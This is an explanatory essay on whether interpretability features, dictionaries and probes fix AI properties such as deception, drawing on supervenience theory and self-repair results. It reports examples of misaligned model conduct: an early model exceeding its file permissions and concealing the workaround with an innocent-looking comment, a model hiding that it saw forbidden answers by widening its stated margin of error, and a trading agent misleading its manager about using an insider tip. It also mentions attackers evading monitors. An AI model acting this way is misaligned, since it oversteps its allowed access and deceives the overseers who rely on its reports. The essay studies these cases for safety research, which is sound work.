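# Whether interpretable features fix the safety-relevant properties of AI systems

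## What are interpretable features, and what would it mean for them to fix a property?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often describe this in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that a person can name, such as "text in French" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". Some features have names that bear directly on safety, such as "deception", "secrecy" and "manipulation", and developers have begun to look at these when they assess a new model. Whether that is sound depends on whether two AI systems with all the same features could still differ, with one deceptive and the other honest. If they could not, the features fix the property. Philosophers, who have long asked this kind of question about minds and brains, say that such a property supervenes on the features.

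In April 2026, Anthropic described such a case in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of the model had to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. It wrote a workaround that would disable itself after use, and added a comment giving an innocent reason for the clean-up. As the model wrote the decisive line, a feature for "concealed or deceptive actions" became active.

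A researcher who sees this might conclude that the model was deceiving someone at that moment. She might also conclude that it is a deceptive model, that a model is honest if this feature stays inactive, or that next year's model will behave the same way if it has the same feature. The observation supports these claims to very different degrees.

### Activations, features and probes

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each computing a new list from the previous one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a recursion in which a⁽⁰⁾ is the input, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for each layer l, and the last list is the output. These lists are the network's activations. The weights are the numbers inside the functions f⁽ˡ⁾. They are fixed after training, while the activations change with every word the model reads or writes.

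A list of m numbers is a point in a space with m axes, one for each neuron. It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing. Often it does not: Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a single neuron that responds both to cats and to cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the space instead of an axis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state the basic model as

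h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where h is the list of activations at some layer, fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present, wᵢ is its direction, and the number of features d is larger than m.

A model can represent more features than it has dimensions. Suppose one number h carries two features, each zero or positive, and the first pushes h up while the second pushes it down, so that h = f₁ − f₂. If the features are rare, they will seldom be present together, so reading any positive h as the first feature and any negative h as the second will almost always be right. This method depends on ignoring values below zero when reading h for the first feature and −h for the second. Shi and colleagues point out that a purely linear reading of h leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. In larger spaces, the directions need to be only nearly perpendicular, not opposite, and Bereska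 and Gavves give the number of such directions in n dimensions as proportional to exp(n). A reading along one direction then picks up a little of every other feature that overlaps with it, which is called interference.

This model begins with features that somebody has already specified. In a trained network nobody knows them in advance, and researchers have to estimate them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a small number of ingredients. For an input x it gives

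h(x) = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ + ε(x)

Here b is a constant bias, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on input x. Training pushes the autoencoder to keep the error ε(x) small and most of the strengths at zero. The full set of directions is the feature dictionary, which stays the same across inputs while the strengths vary. The error is the part of the network's activity that the dictionary does not account for, and it matters later whether that part could contain something relevant to safety. Anthropic trained its autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, using a snapshot of the network from the later stages of its training.

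Once the autoencoder has found the features, someone, often another language model, labels each one by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), which works with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, lists features such as number 97485 in layer 5, "deception and perception", and number 102546 in layer 28, "confidentiality and secrecy". Several different features in the list carry the same label, "reveal". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes from the philosophy of mind a distinction between a representation's vehicle (the direction in activation space) and its content (whatever the direction stands for). The autoencoder supplies only the vehicle, and the label is a hypothesis about the content. The usual test of a label is whether it predicts when the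 feature will be active on new text, which doesn't show what the feature does inside the network.

To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property, then collects examples with and without it, records the activations, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the simplest case the classifier is another direction v and a threshold, and the probe labels an example "deceptive" when the product v·h exceeds the threshold. According to Joshi and colleagues, if a probe predicts from some layer whether a model will refuse a request, this shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, because the model might not use the information there, or the information could reflect something earlier in the network that drives both the activations and the behaviour.

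### Deceiving now and being deceptive

Williams and colleagues summarise the standard philosophical account, which defines deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. Lying is narrower because it requires an assertion that the speaker does not believe, whereas a feint in football deceives without words. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes all produce falsehoods without deception. The property that matters here is strategic deception, which is systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about an outcome. This definition depends heavily on the word "trying", and it is controversial whether language models have intentions at all.

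*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts a well-known example in which researchers told a model to manage a stock portfolio, pressured it with an email about the company's poor results, and gave it an insider tip. When the model later reported on its trading, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit to using the tip, and it gave its manager a misleading account. In these cases, the written reasoning shows that the manager's false belief served to hide the model's use of the tip.

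The same paper separates the capacity to deceive from the propensity to do so. Nobody disputes that models have the capacity, since they will deceive when instructed. Propensity depends on what a model does unprompted, and over what range of circumstances. Talk of "deception features" tends to blur a related distinction between the momentary state of deceiving and the standing trait of being disposed to deceive. A model can have the trait while it is translating a recipe and nothing deceptive is happening inside it, just as a glass is fragile while it sits on the shelf.

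Another episode in Anthropic's system card shows how short-lived the state can be. An early version of the model was instructed not to read certain records that contained the answer to its task, but it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer anyway. None of the features that worried Anthropic's researchers was active when the model wrote the search, which suggested to them that the breach was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion followed when the model widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less exact. The network changed state within a single task, while its weights and the feature dictionary stayed the same.

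Goal content, meaning what a system aims at, raises a further problem. A chatbot rewarded in training for good ratings from users might have come to aim at their welfare or at their approval, and for most questions the two aims produce the same helpful answer. A feature for "the user is pleased" would not settle which aim the chatbot has, because a system can represent a pleased user in order to predict one. Williams and colleagues distinguish a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it. For example, a system can believe that the house is on fire without intending that it should be. Reading a goal off a network's features therefore requires finding both what the features represent and what role the representation plays. Goals also usually persist from one conversation to the next, so goal content is more like a trait than a state.

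### Supervenience

*Supervenience* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005), by Brian McLaughlin and Karen Bennett, sums up supervenience in the slogan that there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference. For example, if a forger copies an El Greco molecule for molecule, the copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, though its price and painter may differ. The arrangement of colours therefore supervenes on the molecules. Here, A contains properties like deceptiveness, and B, the base, contains facts about features. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* restates the relation in terms of determination: B determines A when sameness in B implies sameness in A. This report uses "fix" in that sense.

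Jaegwon Kim, who in *Concepts of supervenience* (1984) and later papers did much to make the idea precise, distinguished a weak form from a strong one. Write x ~B y for "x and y are exactly alike in every B-property", and call a complete way that things might have been a possible world. Then:

- **Weak:** for every world w, and all x and y in w, if x ~B y then x ~A y.
- **Strong:** for all worlds w₁ and w₂, every x in w₁ and every y in w₂, if x ~B y then x ~A y.

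If safety-relevant properties weakly supervene on features, any two systems in the same world with the same features must also have the same safety-relevant properties. But systems with a given set of features could all be honest in one world and all be deceptive in another. Under strong supervenience, systems with the same features must have the same safety-relevant properties even if they are in different worlds.

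The encyclopedia gives whether a person has ever said anything true as an example of a property that supervenes weakly but not strongly. Two people in the same world who have asserted exactly the same propositions must be alike in this respect. If they live in different worlds, where the facts differ, one may have said something true when the other has not, because truth depends on something outside the speaker. For properties that depend only on what is inside a thing, weak and strong supervenience arguably coincide. So the difference between Kim's two forms will matter for deception and goals to the extent that these depend on a network's surroundings or history.

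Kim's 1984 formulation uses a box, □, for "necessarily":

- **Weak:** □∀x ∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx & ∀y(Gy → Fy))]
- **Strong:** □∀x ∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx & □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

On the strong version, necessarily, anything deceptive has some feature property G such that, necessarily, everything with G is deceptive. The weak version drops the second "necessarily". These formulas are slightly stronger than the comparisons above, because they require every deceptive system to have some particular feature property that guarantees deception. The formulas and the comparisons are equivalent if the base can include combinations built with "not", "and", "or", "all" and "some", so that "lacks feature 12 but has feature 40" counts as a fact about features. The comparison form is more convenient for networks because we can test it directly. A matched pair, meaning two networks that are alike in the base but differ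 in the property, refutes it.

Supervenience is different from correlation, though the two are easy to confuse. A feature that is active in 99 of every 100 deceptive episodes and 1 of every 100 honest ones would be an excellent detector of deception. But deception would not supervene on it, because some deceptive episodes would match some honest ones in that feature. Now suppose that two features are each active half the time, independently of one another, and that a model deceives exactly when one of them is active without the other. Neither feature alone correlates with deception, but deception supervenes on the pair, because together they determine whether the model deceives.

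Supervenience also differs from causation. Researchers test for causes by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations and watching what the model does. Anthropic steered an "unsafe and risky code" feature on a task in which the model had searched for login credentials. The model searched less when the feature was turned down, because it continued the task by ordinary means, and also when the feature was turned well up, because it stopped and refused. This is good evidence that the feature has effects, but it leaves open whether two episodes could match in every feature and still differ in what the model was doing.

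Supervenience can hold trivially. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, being identical to oneself supervenes on being an antique, because everything is identical to itself and so no two things differ in that respect. Likewise, if it turned out that no network can have intentions, and deception requires them, deception would supervene on features simply because no two networks could differ in it. A supervenience claim therefore states a pattern without explaining it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes the general worry that supervenience may only indicate that one thing determines another, without being the determining relation itself.

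If deceptiveness supervenes on features, then networks with the same features are alike in deceptiveness, but networks that are alike in deceptiveness may still have quite different features. Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, ties this to multiple realizability, the possibility that different underlying arrangements produce the same property. A researcher who knows which features accompany deception in one model therefore cannot conclude that a second model is honest just because it lacks those features, since it may deceive by other means.

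### Four bases and three scopes

"The features" can mean several things, and a claim that is indefensible under one meaning may be almost trivially true under another. Four candidates for the base, ordered from least to most inclusive, are enough to sort the arguments.

| Base | What two networks must share | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | The same list of features | When each feature is active |
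| Activity | The dictionary, and the strength of every feature on every input | What each feature does to the others and to the output |
| Circuit | All of this, and the connections through which features act on one another | Whatever the features leave out, including the error term |
| Weights | Every parameter, in the same architecture | Only things outside the network, such as its history and surroundings |

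As long as the method of extracting features stays the same, each base in the table includes the ones above it. A property that supervenes on the dictionary therefore also supervenes on every base below it. If a matched pair has the same circuits but differs in deception, that counts against the claim that deception supervenes on circuits, and also against the claim that it supervenes on the dictionary or the activity base.

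The dictionary alone cannot fix the momentary state, because the model in the database episode had the same dictionary throughout and was concealing something for only part of the time. The dictionary seems hardly better as a base for the trait, because a model needs some representation of deception to understand a spy novel. For example, Anthropic's monitoring flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak strength reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set, and the researchers then had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

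For the state, the obvious evidence is the activity on the present input, throughout the text in which the model pursues its aim. Assessing the trait would require the activity on every input the model could receive, including those no tester has thought of. Nobody can record all of that, so researchers sample from it and hope the sample is representative.

Steering experiments like the one above give a reason to add connections. We can't tell from a feature's strength alone what effects it has, and Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training, the later phase of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If the same strength can have different effects at different stages, then two networks could have the same feature activity but differ in how it affects their behavior.

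Two networks with the same architecture and weights compute the same function, so for a given architecture, the weights fix any property that depends only on this computation. The interesting question is whether a less detailed description that a person could read would also fix such properties.

The claim also varies on a second scale, its scope. In the narrowest version, if one model has the same features on two inputs, it is deceiving on both or on neither. The middle version covers all existing models, and the widest covers all possible models.

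Validating a probe on one model supports claims only at the narrowest scope. The probe's direction v is a list of numbers that refers to the axes of one layer in one network, so it has no fixed meaning in another network, even one of the same size. A developer can train a new probe on a second model, but that only establishes a second link within a single model and doesn't yet show a common base. Even within one model, the validation covers only inputs like those in the test set, and Joshi and colleagues note that findings that hold on a test set often fail when the inputs change.

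A claim about all existing models is easy to overrate. Today's large models share much of their architecture and training text, and a link between a feature and a behaviour might hold in all of them for that reason alone. The link would then be a regularity, something that happens to be so. It would fall short even of Kim's weak supervenience, which concerns what *cannot* happen in any possible world.

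Strong supervenience is a claim at the widest scope, that of all possible networks. "Possible" here can mean any network that the laws of nature would allow someone to build and run, since stranger possibilities do not bear on what developers should worry about. A single matched pair refutes the claim, even if researchers built both networks on purpose and nobody would ever deploy either. This makes the widest claim the easiest to refute, but it also makes a refutation less informative, because a contrived pair is little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce one. Developers most want to know about the next system they will train, which is not yet among the existing models and is a very particular case among the possible ones.

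## What is the case that features do fix such properties?

The case for supervenience starts from an ordinary fact about neural networks, which is that they are computations with no hidden ingredients. It can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's weights and architecture, together with its input and the random seed for sampling its output, fix what the model does.
2. What a model does, and how it computes what it does, fix whether it is deceiving anyone and what its goals are.
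3. A complete account of the model's features and their connections leaves out nothing that bears on deception or goals.
4. Therefore, the features and connections fix whether the model is deceiving anyone and what its goals are.

The seed is needed because a language model only gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate program draws one. The draws look random, but the program repeats them whenever it starts from the same seed. The first premise has to cover every input and every seed if it is to apply to deceptiveness as a standing trait as well as to a single deceptive episode.

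Hardly anyone rejects the first premise. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that researchers know a network's causal structure "with complete certainty", down to the individual parameter, which is rarely true of anything else scientists study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that networks are deterministic functions, but they distinguish the model from the system that acts in the world. A chatbot, for example, is a system that contains a model, a sampler, often tools, and sometimes other models. The premise still holds if search results and tool outputs count as input. However, if several models work together, an account of one model's features will not cover what the whole system does.

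Externalists object to the second premise because they hold that what a goal is about depends partly on history or surroundings outside the network. Interpretivists object because they doubt that there is always a definite fact about a system's goals for anything to fix. The phrase "how it computes" is needed because behaviour alone seems not to be enough to fix safety-relevant properties. Two models could give the same answers to every question anyone has asked, even though one might report its mistakes because it expects an audit and the other might report them regardless.

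Most technical criticism is aimed at the third premise, either because existing dictionaries are incomplete or because some of what a network has learned may not be stored in features. The premise as worded also comes close to assuming the conclusion, so it needs support that doesn't mention deception. The obvious support would be an account of features and their connections that could reproduce the network's activations at every layer and its output. Such an account would capture the whole computation, including any part that bears on deception. This would require the autoencoder's error term ε(x) to be zero, or at least never to make a difference, and the connections between features to do everything that the weights do.

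### Marr's levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels for describing a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. A cash register, for example, adds up prices (computation) by adding digits column by column and carrying (algorithm), using gears or transistors (implementation).

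Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a neural network's matrix multiplications, and the chips that perform them, at the implementation level. They think we already know essentially all there is to know formally about this level. Features and circuits belong to the algorithmic level. Deception and goals belong, at least roughly, to the computational level, since they concern what the processing is for.

Supervenience is transitive, so each level in this chain supervenes on every level below it. Suppose that a network's goals supervene on its algorithm and its algorithm supervenes on its weights. Two networks with the same weights then have the same algorithm, and therefore the same goals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly claim that a network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts about it.

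This shows less than it seems to. It was never controversial that the weights fix such properties, and a property can supervene on the bottom level of a chain without supervening on the middle one. For example, a whole number fixes both its value rounded to the nearest ten and whether it is even, but the rounded value doesn't fix whether the original number is even, because 12 and 13 both round to 10. Going from weights to features is a kind of rounding, since its purpose is to drop detail that no person could use. The third premise amounts to the claim that this rounding drops nothing relevant to deception.

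Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, face the same problem with consciousness. They extend Marr's three levels to five and grant that experience supervenes on a system's organisation, which leaves open how fine-grained a description of that organisation has to be. In their illustrative calculations for current language models, the probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which level one takes to matter and how one reads the evidence. They warn that this range shows only how sensitive the result is to assumptions. Still, it suggests that people can agree that a property supervenes on something inside the system and may have settled very little by doing so.

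### Ruling out dangers by listing every feature

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has helped turn the third premise into a research programme. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he compares reverse engineering a network to understanding software. Programmers rarely think about individual processor instructions, but with enough effort they could check any claim about a program against them. Olah hopes that circuits can play the same role for networks. Researchers would break a claim about behaviour down into claims about circuits, some small enough to settle by mathematical reasoning.

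He wants to work from the bottom up because starting from the top makes it easy to find false support for a hypothesis. His example is an image classifier that detects dog heads. A layer just before the dog-head detector may contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very well. A probe trained on that layer will find a "dog head detector" that the network hasn't yet computed.

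Olah's aim for safety is to be able to say things like "a model will never lie". Machine learning usually measures average performance over some range of inputs, while "never" covers the worst case, including inputs unlike anything in training. Nobody can test every input, but a network has a finite number of features, and researchers could go through them all if they had the complete set. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) compares this to having a universal quantifier, the logician's "for all", over the basic units of the network's computation. Being able to say "for all features" goes much of the way toward showing that no circuit of a certain type exists, and therefore that the model will not behave in a certain way on any input. This strategy is now called enumerative safety.

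The proposal is about circuits because every competent model represents deception, so a reviewer cannot reject a model just for having a deception feature. The reviewer needs to know what the feature is connected to, and according to *Toy Models of Superposition*, we can generally make sense of weights only when they connect features that we already understand. But the same paper also notes that superposition makes it hard to know how many features there are to list. Olah himself calls the whole idea vague and highly speculative.

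Enumerative safety also requires more than supervenience, which only concerns how networks compare with one another. A safety team wants to know whether one particular network is deceptive, so it also needs a way to determine this from the list of features. Whether such a way exists is the question of constructability, which supervenience does not settle.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for something less demanding, like a brain scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or deceive. He says Anthropic aims to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027. A scan that catches most problems could rely on features that merely correlate with deception, whereas Olah's "never" requires features that fix whether a model deceives. Olah's and Amodei's hopes correspond roughly to what *Understanding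 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, and pragmatic interpretability. The survey leaves it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough for the failures that behavioural testing handles badly.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, written in a personal capacity by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues against the enumerative strategy. The essay accepts that networks represent many things as directions in activation space. But a catalogue of features is a complete description only if everything the network computes with takes this form and every direction has a meaning that a person can understand. The essay gives the example of a variable that counts how many times some internal procedure has run. The computation would depend on this variable, but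 it wouldn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would struggle to say what it was.

The essay's other main argument borrows an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might store the rule for how knights move and look it up. Or it might represent the rule tacitly, through a collection of circuits and heuristics that together produce only legal knight moves, with no part that stands for the rule. A disposition to mislead might also be tacit. A model could have separate habits of leaving out bad news, rounding figures in a flattering direction and answering a narrower question than the one asked. Whether these habits would amount to *trying* to cause false beliefs is debatable, but they could do much of the same harm, and no single feature would reveal the disposition.

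I don't think tacit representation refutes the third premise by itself. The habits could still be implemented by features and connections, and a full account of these would fix how the model behaves.

The plan of inspecting features one at a time fails. The essay also raises the more damaging possibility that circuits come first and features are only sometimes a by-product of them. If part of the computation runs through activity that belongs to no feature, the premise is false.

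### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more general reason to expect a network to have a readable algorithm. A network that does well on data it has never seen must have picked up regularities from its training data, and regularities allow compression. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. So a network that generalises has internal structure that can be stated more briefly than a list of its inputs and outputs. They call the ideal statement of this structure the network's "ur-explanation" and see interpretability as extracting it. They accept that some ur-explanations will be dull, because networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty heuristics.

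This gives them a standard for judging explanations. Suppose an explanation E predicts that the activations at successive layers will be s₁, s₂, …, and the network's actual activations are x₁, x₂, …. E is *explanatorily faithful* over some distribution of inputs to the extent that each sᵢ matches xᵢ. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the final outputs match. For example, one can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by doing 99 additions or by working out 100 × 101 / 2. Both methods give 5050, so each is a behaviourally faithful explanation of a machine that uses the other, but not an explanatorily faithful one. The same distinction applies to the two models that report their mistakes for different reasons.

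A perfectly faithful explanation in terms of features would be enough to support the third premise, because two networks with the same explanation would then have the same activations at every layer and on every input. In practice, explanations match activations only approximately and over a particular distribution of inputs, whereas a claim that a model "never" does something also covers inputs outside that distribution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they add that people who want guarantees need more precision than people who want to monitor or steer a model. The standard has to be strict for deception, because a small unexplained remainder could cause a rare behaviour.

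Precision also trades off against readability. Copying all the weights would give a perfect match but explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore need a further conjecture, which they call Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that no explanation could convey to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no argument for it, but maintain that interpretability cannot succeed without it. Since features are by definition patterns that a person can name, the third premise depends on the strong form, at least for whatever bears on deception.

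### Many ways to produce the same behaviour

Another objection is that features matter, but there is no single arrangement of them to look for. Philosophers of mind have long used this idea, called multiple realizability, to argue against identifying pain with one kind of brain state, since an octopus might feel pain with a very different brain. If many internal arrangements of a network can likewise produce the same behaviour, a researcher who traces the behaviour to one of them has not found what it consists in, and blocking that arrangement may leave others that still produce it. Attackers can often change a model's internal activity enough to evade a monitor while keeping the behaviour they want, which is some evidence for this objection.

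McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide evidence that involves no attacker. In their self-repair experiment, they disabled parts of a model and measured how the rest responded. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much a layer's output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer when everything else stays the same. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts, let the later layers respond, and recorded how far the score fell.

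At most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. But when McGrath and colleagues knocked out attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more. (Attention layers bring in information from earlier in the text.) They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also did so less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that directly contributed 1 point would lower the score by only about 0.3. Earlier researchers had suspected that such repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but this model was trained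 without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) later looked for the effect on general training text in several families of models, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They removed single attention heads (the components of an attention layer) instead of whole layers. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair across the models, but the amount varied too much between prompts to fit a fixed rule such as "70% everywhere", and sometimes removing a head even raised the score. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, a step that rescales the activations according to their overall size. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, so the rescaling makes whatever remains count for more, without any backup mechanism taking over.

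These results make it plausible that a network has several routes to the same output. They provide little direct evidence about deception, because both experiments tested next-token prediction after artificial damage and measured layers and heads, not features. McGrath and colleagues list whether features also show a Hydra effect as an open question.

### What many realizers cost

Even if deception has a great many realizers, it can still supervene on features. McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a toy model that makes this easy to see:

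y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, and x normally equals u. The backup f is 0 as long as x = u, and becomes u if anything changes x. Normally, the output is y = u + 0 = u. If a researcher sets x to 0, the output is y = 0 + u = u. Two different internal states give the same output, so the output is multiply realizable. But x and f together still fix y, which is all that supervenience requires.

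Some multiple realizability helps the case for features. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a small network whose behaviour depends on its weight matrix W only through the product WᵀW. For any rotation O, (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, so a network with weights OW behaves identically. Each feature points in a new direction but plays the same role. Infinitely many weight settings therefore share one description in terms of features and connections, which is the kind of simplification an algorithmic level is meant to provide.

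The trouble comes from whatever variety remains at the level of features. Let D stand for "is deceptive" and let each G be a complete arrangement of features and connections that suffices for it. Then the condition for being deceptive is

D if and only if G₁ or G₂ or G₃ or …

If deception supervenes on features and connections, there must be a list of the arrangements that make a network deceptive, because one could take the arrangement found in each possible deceptive network and join them all with "or". The list could be long or even infinite.

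A long list of arrangements weakens a finding of honesty much more than a finding of deception. Finding one of the arrangements in a model is enough to show that it is deceptive, but showing that it is honest, as enumerative safety requires, means ruling out all of them, including those nobody has discovered. If the arrangements have nothing in common, a long list is also a poor guide to new models, because knowing the first hundred doesn't help predict the next.

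The list would be manageable if its entries shared an element researchers could look for. For example, strategic deception may always require a representation of what the other party believes, in which case a model without one could not deceive strategically. But a model also needs that representation to explain something clearly or correct a misunderstanding, so its absence would rule out strategic deception only in models too limited to worry about. A useful common element would have to be narrower, such as a connection through which the model's representation of someone's beliefs steers it towards statements that make those beliefs false. Supervenience does not guarantee that all deceptive networks share such a connection, so researchers would have to establish this by experiment.

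## Is there one complete set of features to serve as the base?

The third premise in the argument for supervenience was that a complete account of a model's features and their connections leaves out nothing that bears on deception or goals. This assumes that such an account exists, and talk of "the" features assumes that there is only one. Researchers can test the first assumption by measuring how much of a network's activity a dictionary of features fails to reconstruct. They can test the second by extracting another dictionary from the same network and checking whether the two match.

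What these tests show depends on how much one claims for the features. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim:

| Level | What it claims |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about the feature |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can read the feature's value accurately |
| 3. Identification | The method has recovered the feature's actual direction |
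| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to, both inside the network and in its behaviour |

A higher level does not always imply the ones below it. A feature can also be easy to read (level 2) while its direction is unknown (level 3). The third premise requires something like level 6 for the whole network, and assurance that nothing relevant is missing.

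### What a dictionary misses

Researchers usually report the reconstruction error, the ε(x) left over when a dictionary rebuilds an activation, as a share of the variance in the activations. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The largest had about 34 million features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that Anthropic thought even this was orders of magnitude short of a complete set, but didn't define precisely what a complete set would be.

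Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but the returns diminish. For Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the unexplained share as

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of features. This gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. If the formula held for every n, 18.6% would remain however large the dictionary grew. Shi and colleagues, who collect these figures in their review, warn that this last number is an extrapolation and doesn't prove a limit for all methods. But the error isn't just noise, since large dictionaries tend to do badly on the same passages of text as small ones.

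Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split a model's activity for a concept into a small component, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the small component for that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. They didn't test which part a dictionary would miss, but the result shows that a small unexplained share could matter much more than a large one.

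A more direct measure is how much of the computation passes through the error. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of an 18-layer model with 10 million readable features and traced the paths of influence from input to output. About 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, ran through error terms. Adding the errors back in can make such a replacement match the original model's output on a given prompt. This achieves level 4 but leaves level 6 open, because parts that nobody can read still perform some of the computation. Marks and colleagues (2025) found that removing the errors from another model's main stream of activations severely disrupted that model's performance.

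A dictionary can also rebuild the activations perfectly and still mislead, through what researchers call absorption. Suppose that one feature stands for lying and another for lying about test results, so that the second is present only when the first is. Training rewards the autoencoder for keeping few features active. It could represent a lie about test results with both features, or it could fold the general direction into the specific feature and leave the general one silent. Both options rebuild the activations equally well, but the second is cheaper. In a simple case that Chanin and colleagues (2025) worked out, the average penalty is

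p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Here p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present, p₁₀ is the probability that only the general one is, and δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption). If p₁₁ = 0.01 and p₁₀ = 0.04, complete absorption lowers the penalty from 0.06 to 0.05.

Chanin and colleagues found an example in Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short", but a feature specific to that word did. Switching off the "short" feature cut the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 points on its raw scores, while switching off any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35%. These tests on trained models covered only spelling, and the rates depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand. If the same thing happens with deception, a "deception" feature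 could look excellent on its strongest examples but fail to activate on the kinds of deception that have their own features.

Rare features may never enter the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 entries on those activations. When some features were much more common than others, two popular kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The best architecture recovered 43%. So a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well and still fail at level 3 for most features.

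We have no list of the true features of a real network, but for models trained on chess games, the known state of the board is close to one. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) scored how well single features picked out properties of the board. Their best dictionaries scored 0.48, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. A simple decoder could therefore read the information from the activations, but the dictionaries had no clean features for much of it.

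### "And there are no further features"

Incompleteness matters most for claims that a model *never* does something. Suppose researchers list a network's features and connections and find that none of them could produce deception. To conclude that the network never deceives, they also need to establish that it has no unlisted features that bear on deception.

If features are to fix whether a model ever deceives, the base must therefore include the "no further features" statement. But a dictionary contains only the features that someone has found, and nothing in it can show that the list is complete. A low reconstruction error is some evidence of completeness, but researchers measure it on a sample of inputs. Suppose a model deceives only after a certain phrase, and the sample doesn't contain it. The direction that matters may then be inactive throughout the sample, and the dictionary could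 reconstruct every activation perfectly without it. This would be an extreme case of the bias against rare features, and safety researchers particularly worry about models that deceive only under unusual conditions.

One could guarantee completeness by counting the error term as part of the base, since the features and the error together give the exact activations. But this reduces the claim to the uncontroversial one that the network's full activity and its weights fix what it does. One could also use the neurons themselves as the dictionary, since their values give every activation exactly on every input. This base is also complete, but most of its entries have no clear meaning. Completeness alone is therefore easy to get, but the third premise requires a complete base that people can also interpret.

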